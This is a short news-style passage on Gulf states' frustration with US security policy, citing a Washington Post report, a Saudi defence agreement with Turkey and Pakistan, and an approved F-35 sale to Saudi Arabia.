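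Gulf officials expressed their displeasure in the summer by talking about security arrangements. Three officials and a former American diplomat told the Washington Post in August that five Gulf governments were united in their frustration, and that some had begun to debate whether hosting large US bases was still useful. Saudi Arabia had just signed a mutual defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, which a senior European official called "a signal to the U.S."

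The Gulf states still depended on American equipment, munitions and intelligence, and Iran was still attacking them. "We cannot say no to the United States," one Gulf official told the Post. In September the administration approved the sale of 48 F-35 fighter jets to Saudi Arabia for an estimated $24.3 billion, subject to congressional review. It also allowed Gulf funds to back Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros.
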